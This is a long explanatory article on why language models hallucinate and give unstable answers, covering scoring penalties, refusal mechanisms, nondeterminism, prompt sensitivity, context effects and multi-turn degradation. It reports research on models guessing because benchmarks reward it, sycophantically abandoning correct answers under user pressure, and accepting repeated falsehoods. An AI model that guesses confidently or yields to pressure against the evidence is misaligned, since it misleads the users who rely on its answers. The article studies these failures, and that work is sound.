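At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this as 2; the 2026 version has 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.2 points. The model that guessed on 40 questions would now score 72 − 28 × 3, or −12, while the version that abstained would still score 60.

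Negative marking is an old idea, and some national exams use it. The net score in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is the same rule with a threshold of 0.5. The proposal differs because it would tell the model the penalty and would change the main tests of ability, such as SWE-bench (a test of fixing software), instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

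| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, with wrong answers costing 3 | −56 | −201 |

The last row applies the 0.75 rule to OpenAI's figures. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, so its score is far lower once the penalty is applied. Under this rule, both models would have scored higher by never answering, though OpenAI had not told them about any penalty.

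Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with different instructions. When the instructions stated no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When they encouraged it to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. It gained about one right answer for every ten extra wrong ones, which was enough to overtake o4-mini on accuracy.

They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. With Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions but also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer comparing accuracy would reject the remedy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score for all four models at every penalty tested for wrong answers.

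### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Telling a model the penalty for an error helps only if the model changes its behavior. The four models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. They tested penalties of up to 100 points on models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. At 100 points, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident, yet the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

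Differences between the tests might explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used difficult exam questions and school mathematics, while SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, where a model may more easily detect that it has no answer. The two teams also tested mostly different models. Both sets of results predate the current generation of models, so they may exaggerate the problem today. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an early attempt to train models to follow stated thresholds also failed to make them behave differently at different thresholds.

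Kalai and colleagues make a strong case that accuracy tests reward guessing, but a weaker one that the tests are why today's models guess. They did not compare otherwise identical models trained for accuracy and for a score that penalizes wrong answers. OpenAI wrote in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, while the usual tests still rewarded guesses, so developers can evidently resist the incentive if they accept some loss of accuracy.

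### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Neither argument depends on how a model works internally. Researchers who study model internals have looked for the point at which the network starts to answer or decline. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a language or a topic.

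*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found features that respond to whether a model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a movie. Changing the strength of these features while the model was running could make it refuse to answer about names it recognized, or invent details about names it did not. The features are therefore probably part of the cause of these behaviors and not just a by-product.

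The researchers found the features using the base model, but the same changes worked in the chat model. They infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This would fit the argument about pretraining, because the base model already distinguishes names it has facts about from other names, and later training can connect that distinction to a refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model declines to answer by default. When it recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal and the model answers. The researchers checked this account by suppressing some features, strengthening others and observing how the output changed.

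This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. The researchers give the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks, for example, the title of one of his papers, and the model then produces a plausible title. This account comes from a limited set of cases, since the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

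*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order of events in ten other models, all open and with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared each model's scores, just before the first token of a reply, for the best opening of an answer and the best opening of an abstention. On average, the answer scored higher for 27% of the questions that had no supportable answer. The higher-scoring option matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

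Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, about 5% of the total in a typical model. Components that promote answering act in earlier layers, and components that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the early components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the late ones even a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers.

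In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is the default and recognition removes it, while in these ten models a tendency to answer builds up first and abstention has to overcome it. The difference may come from the models or from the questions. An unfamiliar name is a clear cue, but many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions contained nothing unfamiliar. They had no definite answer, or came with passages that did not contain the answer. On both accounts, a model can still answer when it carries a signal that it should abstain.

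A language model may have an internal signal for declining to answer but none for making an answer up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search through 32,768 features of a small model. One feature produced the opening of a refusal, but none marked wrong answers in general. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. A monitor that looks for a single "making this up" feature may therefore have nothing to detect, at least in small models.

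These findings suggest how the context could trigger an unsupported answer in a pipeline. Suppose a customer asks the online shop how long its warranty on a famous brand's headphones lasts, and the search stage returns a policy that covers returns but not warranties. The brand's name could activate the familiar-name features and weaken the model's tendency to decline to answer. The model has seen many warranties in training, so it could easily answer "two years", although nothing in the context supports that.

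That last step goes beyond the evidence. The work on familiar names used questions about the named person or thing, not long contexts in which a name appears next to a document that lacks the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested passages with missing answers but did not vary how familiar the names were. A direct test would replace the famous brand with an invented one and keep the question and policy the same. If the model then made up fewer warranty periods, the familiar name was part of the cause.

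## How wording, format and chance change the answer

Comparing a model's answers about a famous brand and an invented one works only if each prompt gets consistent answers across runs. If the same prompt produces an answer of "two-year warranty" on one run and a refusal on the next, a difference between the two brands might be due to chance.

Nondeterminism is variation in output between repeated runs on identical input. Prompt sensitivity is a change in output when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. An application can have either problem without the other, and fixing nondeterminism does not reduce prompt sensitivity.

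### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding, which temperature zero selects, should give one reply per prompt. In practice the probabilities themselves can shift slightly between runs.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it rounds 1234 down to 1230, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

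Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the varying order of additions in LLMs to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, to save time, and the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

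The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then rewrote parts of the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

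Rounding matters most when more than one token has a substantial probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If rounding changes one token, the model generates the rest of the reply from different text, and a long chain of reasoning gives this more chances to happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found more variation in reasoning models than in others. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 greatly reduced this variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, across 12 such set-ups, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition,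 differed by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens.

Many developers cannot set the temperature to zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own service rejects the setting for its reasoning models, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to its documentation, accepts the setting but ignores it. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, accepted a temperature for GPT-5.5 that OpenAI does not support. A developer can therefore ask for temperature zero, see no error message and still get random sampling.

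Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers of commercial services now get them. The test accessed each model through two services, for a total of 14 deployments. Each of the 70 prompts contained one requirement and public documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two days.

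Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. On the first day, GPT-6 Luna changed its label on 18 of the 70 prompts through Microsoft's Azure service, and GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 through OpenAI's own service. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none within a day, but one or two of its labels differed on the second day. The cited passages changed more often than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's service, changed its label on 11 prompts and the passages it cited on 23. In one case it answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

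We cannot tell from these figures how much of the variation came from rounding. Eight of the deployments rejected temperature zero and four ignored it, so ordinary sampling probably caused much of the variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature zero, and four of its labels changed through Anthropic's service and none through Amazon's. Suzuki's experiment on a private server isolates the effect of batching better. When eight programs sent requests at once to Gemma 4 31B, an open model, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. Fixing the order of additions removed this variation across all 350 outputs but made the run 18% longer.

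Nondeterminism also complicates tests of wording. Two runs of the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna through Azure gave different labels about 14% of the time. A tester who tried two wordings once each would see labels change about that often even if the wording had no effect, so each wording needs several runs.

### Steady answers that change with the prompt

A deterministic system gives the same output for the same input, but it can give different outputs for two wordings of the same question. For example, a deterministic refund pipeline could refuse every customer who used one wording and refund every customer who used another.

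Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, looked for this pattern in a scientific task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received statistics on 127 genes whose activity might differ between two kinds of tissue, and had to pick the 20 most likely to be real findings. Over ten runs at temperature zero, each model gave nearly the same list for a given prompt. When Riasat compared the lists from two similar prompts, GPT-5.2's had 17 of 20 genes in common, Gemini's had 3 and Claude's had all 20.

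The two prompts differ in meaning, although Riasat describes them as equivalent. One instruction was to use both the size of the difference and the strength of the statistical evidence, while the other was to go primarily by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Gemini's changed list may therefore have been correct, and Claude's identical lists may have been the failure. In a separate ranking test, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. The experiment is weak evidence of prompt sensitivity but good evidence that a perfectly repeatable answer can be wrong.

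### Two measures of sensitivity

In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories. For both, the tester rewords the instructions many times and counts how often the model puts each text in each category.

Sensitivity describes one text:

sensitivity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln C

C is the number of categories, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of wordings that put the text in each category. The result is 0 if every wording gives the same category and 1 if the wordings spread evenly over all the categories. The tester can calculate this without knowing the right answers.

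Consistency compares two texts that belong in the same category:

consistency = 1 − ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The p's are the shares for one text and the q's are those for the other. The result is 1 if the shares match exactly and 0 if the two texts are never put in the same category.

Suppose the online shop adds a stage that sorts messages into returns, cancellations and warranty claims. A tester words its instructions in ten ways and tries them on four messages, all of which are really about returns:

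| Message | Returns | Cancellations | Warranty claims | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For message B, −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) is 0.673. Dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives 0.61. Message D has the same ideal score as message A, although the stage gets it wrong every time.

The consistency of A and B is 1 − ½ (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.6. For A and D it is 0, and for B and C it is 0.9. Errica and colleagues interpret high consistency among sensitive texts as a sign that the same rewordings cause the same mistakes, so that one change to the prompt might fix them all. The formula does not fully support this interpretation, because it uses only the totals. B's four errors and C's five could come from nine different wordings and the consistency would still be 0.9, so a developer has to check which wordings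 failed.

Measuring sensitivity to wording has helped researchers find unclear instructions. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort questions by the type of answer they call for, using 30 wordings of the task. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and belonged in the category "Number". When the researchers added a sentence telling the model that questions about dates belong there, sensitivity fell for all ten questions and correct answers rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Part of the measured sensitivity therefore came from the original instructions, which did not specify whether a date counts as a number.

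### How large the effects have been

The most cited figure is a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between two prompt formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh (2026) notes in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on reducing the problem. The figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only formatting details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. It used a program called FormatSpread, which samples plausible formats for a task and reports the expected range of performance across them. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training on instructions did not remove the effect. How well a format worked for one model was also a poor predictor of how well it would work for another.

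That figure describes models from 2023, and it is a maximum. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* (ICLR Blogposts) notes that such measures include the worst prompt found, which may be one nobody would use in practice.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) says that models "often break down" when the order of a sentence changes or the context is misleading, but the declines it measured were mild. Alkaeed tested five models, all of them now old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions per condition, with medical terms swapped for synonyms or sentences rearranged. Scores for similarity to the reference answers, valid replies and following instructions fell by about 2 to 8 points. GPT-3.5's share of valid replies, for example, fell from 99% to 96% with synonyms and to 94% with rearranged sentences.

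Some of the changes also altered the meaning. One listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". A similarity score can also miss the errors that matter most in medicine, as Alkaeed acknowledges, because "no sign of infection" closely resembles "sign of infection". The study therefore provides little evidence about how often current models change a diagnosis because of wording.

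Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used newer models and checked the replies by program. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. In the first experiment, each model had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as using or avoiding certain words. Eliav presented the rules as plain text, prose, a table or markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. The number of rules mattered far more than the format:

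| Model | All rules followed, 10 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 9% | 1% |

Part of this collapse occurs because each added rule is another chance to fail. A model that followed each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in 74% of essays with 10 rules but only 9% of essays with 80.

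Switching between markdown and plain text usually changed compliance, the share of rules a model followed, by about two points or less. Format mattered more for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 80 rules, its compliance was 11 points lower when the rules were written as prose than as plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the affected replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

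The second experiment asked for facts from an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional places, guilds and creatures. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model got at least 98% of the answers right in every format. At the 128,000-token level, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other three formats. Plain text was the shortest of the four, so length cannot explain that gap. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 instead did best with plain text, at 87%, and worst with markdown and prose, at 67%. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, asked three times each, so small differences mean little, but a gap of more than 40 points is hard to attribute to chance.

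Most of the wrong answers behind that 67% for markdown were refusals, in which the model replied that it had insufficient information. Across all formats and lengths, no model made up an answer to a question about a fact missing from the text. In this experiment, at least, a bad format led to more missing answers than invented ones.

### A mathematical account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why two wordings with one meaning lead to different probabilities. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Write h₀ for the hidden state of one wording and h₁ for that of the other. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes over a short distance from its slope at the starting point. Applied to the probability p of the correct next token, it gives an approximate limit:

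|change in ln p| ≤ ‖slope at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. Rewording can make little difference if the slope is gentle or if the model represents the two wordings similarly. A limit of 0.1 allows the probability to rise by about 10%, and a limit of 2 allows it to grow more than sevenfold.

Liu and Chu measured the slope and the distance between two wordings in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the slope became gentler in the later layers, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70. By contrast, in an image classifier they tested, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together in every stage except the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they do not group prompts by meaning.

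The experiments support a more modest claim, that the distance between hidden states is part of the mechanism. Within each model family, models with a higher limit also scored higher on a separate measure of sensitivity. Making the two hidden states equal at one layer reduced sensitivity, but this is largely expected, because it removes the difference before later layers can act on it. A high limit allows a large change but does not produce one, and the approximation is reliable only over short distances.

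The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled the image data to a common size before measuring, which caps any distance at 2. They cannot have done the same for the language model if its distances reached 70. Without this rescaling, hidden states would also move further apart if they became larger from layer to layer.

In one of the models, typing errors shifted the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Typing errors break words into unfamiliar tokens, while swapping in a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

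### Is the effect partly a scoring error?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the answer options and takes the highest as the model's choice, regardless of what the model would write. Other methods search the reply for an exact string. With either approach, a new format can change how the model phrases a correct answer and cause the scoring program to mark it wrong.

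One study tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. It scored the replies with older methods and with a second LLM that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under the older scoring, Gemma 2, a small open model, got between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, was 0.28 under the older scoring and 0.005 with the LLM judge. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 values that far apart could not have so small a standard deviation, so this is probably a slip for 0.017. On mathematics problems, where the older program could recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly steady results.

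This objection is strong against the largest gaps, but Hua and colleagues did not rerun the FormatSpread tasks, so their results don't show how much of the 76-point gap would remain. The objection is much weaker against sensitivity in general, and the best evidence against it is in their own paper. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share was 52%.

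Hua and colleagues treat these numbers as a sign of stability. That is reasonable for ranking models, because the questions a model gets wrong under one template are offset by others it gets right, so the average barely changes. But a customer asks only one question, and for 27% of the questions the wording could decide whether the answer was right. Sadrieh's measurements are consistent with this. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example, so no single wording was best for every example.

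Like rigid scorers, some programs in a pipeline accept only an exact output format. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the model had to return its diagnosis under the key "answer". After a change of vocabulary, it gave the right diagnosis under the key "My answer is". A human reader or an LLM judge would accept that, but a program in the next stage that looked for "answer" would find nothing. The wrong key would therefore cause a real failure in a pipeline, although marking the response wrong in a test of medical knowledge would be a measurement error. Many services let developers impose a fixed output structure, which prevents this kind of failure but doesn't stop the diagnosis itself from changing.

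### Reducing sensitivity itself

If the sensitivity comes from an unclear instruction, as with the questions about dates, adding one sentence may be enough. Otherwise, a pipeline can ask the model the same question in several wordings and combine the answers. Sadrieh describes one such method, Ask Me Anything, which has outperformed a single carefully tuned prompt. However, using five wordings takes five model calls for every input, and the model remains as sensitive to wording as before.

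Averaging also helps only when most wordings give the right answer. If five wordings fail independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes those answers steadier but less accurate.

A developer who can retrain the model may be able to reduce its sensitivity to wording. One method is to train on many wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that this raised accuracy the most but did not reliably make individual answers steadier. The wordings interfere with one another during training. Each one produces a gradient, a set of small proposed changes to the model's parameters, and for 57% of the parameters at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the total change.

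Sadrieh's remedy adapts a technique for merging separately trained models. For each parameter, the training program finds the direction of change that most wordings produce and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, the ordinary average is about +0.03, while the new method gives +0.25. One version first discards the smallest changes, and another discards some at random and scales up the rest.

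In tests on four models from two families, this nearly halved the variance of results on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical swing fell by somewhat less than 30%. The benefit appeared when all of a model's parameters were trained, and methods that train only a small add-on did not achieve the same result. Another approach, which penalizes the model during training for answering two wordings of the same prompt differently, worked on tasks like those in the training data but not on others. A company that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't access its parameters, so its remaining options are clearer instructions and extra calls to the model.

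## How other material in the context changes the answer

A model may answer an identically worded question differently depending on the documents, tool results and earlier messages around it. To find out why, researchers keep the question fixed and vary one feature of the context, such as its length or where the needed fact appears.

### Where the needed fact appears

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), gave models a question and a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and much lower when it was in the middle.

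One proposed cause is attention, the calculation that determines how strongly each token in the context influences the next one. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes research in which tokens at the start and end of the context received disproportionate attention regardless of their meaning. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces the pattern to the structure of transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. In its mathematical model, the first and last tokens have an advantage before any training, and the dip in the middle grew deeper over the first 100 training steps.

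Later training seems to overcome most of the effect, even though that paper calls it a structural inevitability. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 documents per question, 500 questions per language and five positions for the document with the answer. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Chance alone will usually produce a small gap between the best and worst of five positions, so 2.1 and 2.7 points are close to no effect. In Arabic, the gap was still 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4, but 1.2 for GPT-5.2.

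Position may matter even less in real searches, which return misleading passages as well as useful ones. A weak position reduces the influence of both kinds, and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research that found position had only a marginal effect for this reason.

### Whether length alone does harm

A model might find the right fact in a long context and still use it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by giving a model the facts of a problem, then filler from essays, then the question. They separately had the model recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

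Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, in case the essays had distracted the model, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The only difference from the short version was that the facts and the question were numbered as thousands of tokens apart. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 19.6 points from 86.1%, and Mistral 7B's fell by 15.1 points from 64.5%. The researchers suggest that training leaves models with a bias about position, so that they handle unusually large distances poorly.

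Masking rules out distraction but doesn't change the distance between the facts and the question. In another test, the researchers put the spaces before the facts, which kept that distance short but left thousands of extra tokens for the model to attend to. Accuracy also fell in this test, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. No single test removed both the distance and the extra tokens, so the drop attributed to "length alone" may have more than one cause.

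Larger models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 spaces in the middle, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points on the mathematics problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0's mathematics score rose.

More recent results suggest that tens of thousands of extra tokens now do little harm to an easy task. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems placed at the end of contexts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, filled with other problems and their solutions. Every model solved between 86% and 100% of the problems at every length, and accuracy did not decline steadily as the context grew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all 50 problems at all three lengths. Longer contexts can still cause errors, which became common in Eliav's encyclopedia test at about 128,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and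 at 512,000 for Claude Sonnet 5. The number of errors depended heavily on the format.

### Irrelevant material

GSM-NoOp, a test that researchers at Apple published in 2024, adds a clause to a school mathematics problem that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Almost every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a model trained on such problems may learn to use them all.

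Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a more current picture, because it included four newer models and varied the kind of filler separately from its length. One kind was other mathematics problems with worked solutions. The other was the same sort of problems without solutions. The table shows the share of 50 problems that each model solved with 8,000 tokens of context:

| Model | Among solved problems, at the end | Among solved problems, in the middle | Among unsolved problems, at the end | Among unsolved problems, in the middle |
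|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 90% | 100% | 44% |

The effect of a question's position depends on what surrounds it. Three of the four models did about as well when the question was in the middle of solved problems as when it was at the end. All four did much worse when the surrounding problems were unsolved, although the length and position were the same.

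The models could still solve the problems. Keeping the problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end brought accuracy within 4 points of the score for the end position alone in all nine models. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some of these errors may come from failing to identify which problem to solve, rather than from overlooking a fact, since a page of unsolved problems contains many plausible requests. Either fault would cause a pipeline to produce a wrong answer.

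For the online shop, this suggests that the irrelevant cancellation policy is more dangerous than an irrelevant page about gift cards, because the policy could plausibly answer a question about refunds.

### Conflicting statements

Sometimes the extra material contradicts the right answer. The University of Arizona's 2026 news release *Study: Generative AI Succumbs To Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument* describes a test of seven models in long conversations that repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, which the researchers attribute to there being less training data on them. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within one conversation. Four of the seven, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected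 every error when they got a second chance.

All seven models are now old, and the release does not report how often each one accepted a falsehood. Its ranking of "persuadable" models is also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested the effect of repetition more directly. In a simulated office, several agents arranged a meeting through shared message boards, and some of them kept posting the false claim that one participant was traveling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the same agent again after removing some of the messages:

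| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single message that mattered most | 50% |
| Several messages chosen at random | 41% |
| The same number, chosen by a method that scores each message's influence | 2% |

The last measure also raised correct answers from 18% to 80%. The random removal served as a control and showed that shortening the conversation was not enough. Removing one message had little effect because other copies of the claim remained. The researchers selected cases in which the falsehood had already worked once, so the 58% is not a general rate of deception.

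The newest models also change their answers when a user disagrees, but not all in response to the same kind of remark. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed a question, the model's answer and one further line from the user, then asked for the answer again. Their control deleted the user's line and kept everything else, because models sometimes change an answer without any pressure. Across 240 short moral stories, the added line raised the share of changed verdicts by these amounts:

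| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten models, the ranking by response to opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by response to disputes, so a test that uses only one kind of remark does not reliably predict how a model will respond to the other. The opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers had differed than on stories where they had all agreed. Similarly, in the Arizona result on obscure topics, models gave way more when they had less basis for an answer. Claude Opus 5 did not give way even on stories where its repeated answers had differed.

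The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing down any calculation. Adding "Are you sure?" after every draft in a pipeline could therefore improve one model's answers and worsen another's.

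### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The earlier part of a conversation can also cause errors even when everything in it is true. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to reach 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces give his sister's part in the fight, the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate.

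A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the problem per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. For example, a model that knows only that someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 might answer three hours. Once it learns that 8 snowballs melt each hour, it has to discard that answer and calculate 60/12, or five hours.

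Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several turns. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces in a single message as a list, and the models kept 95% of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the instructions over several turns rather than from splitting and rewording them. In a further test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the loss.

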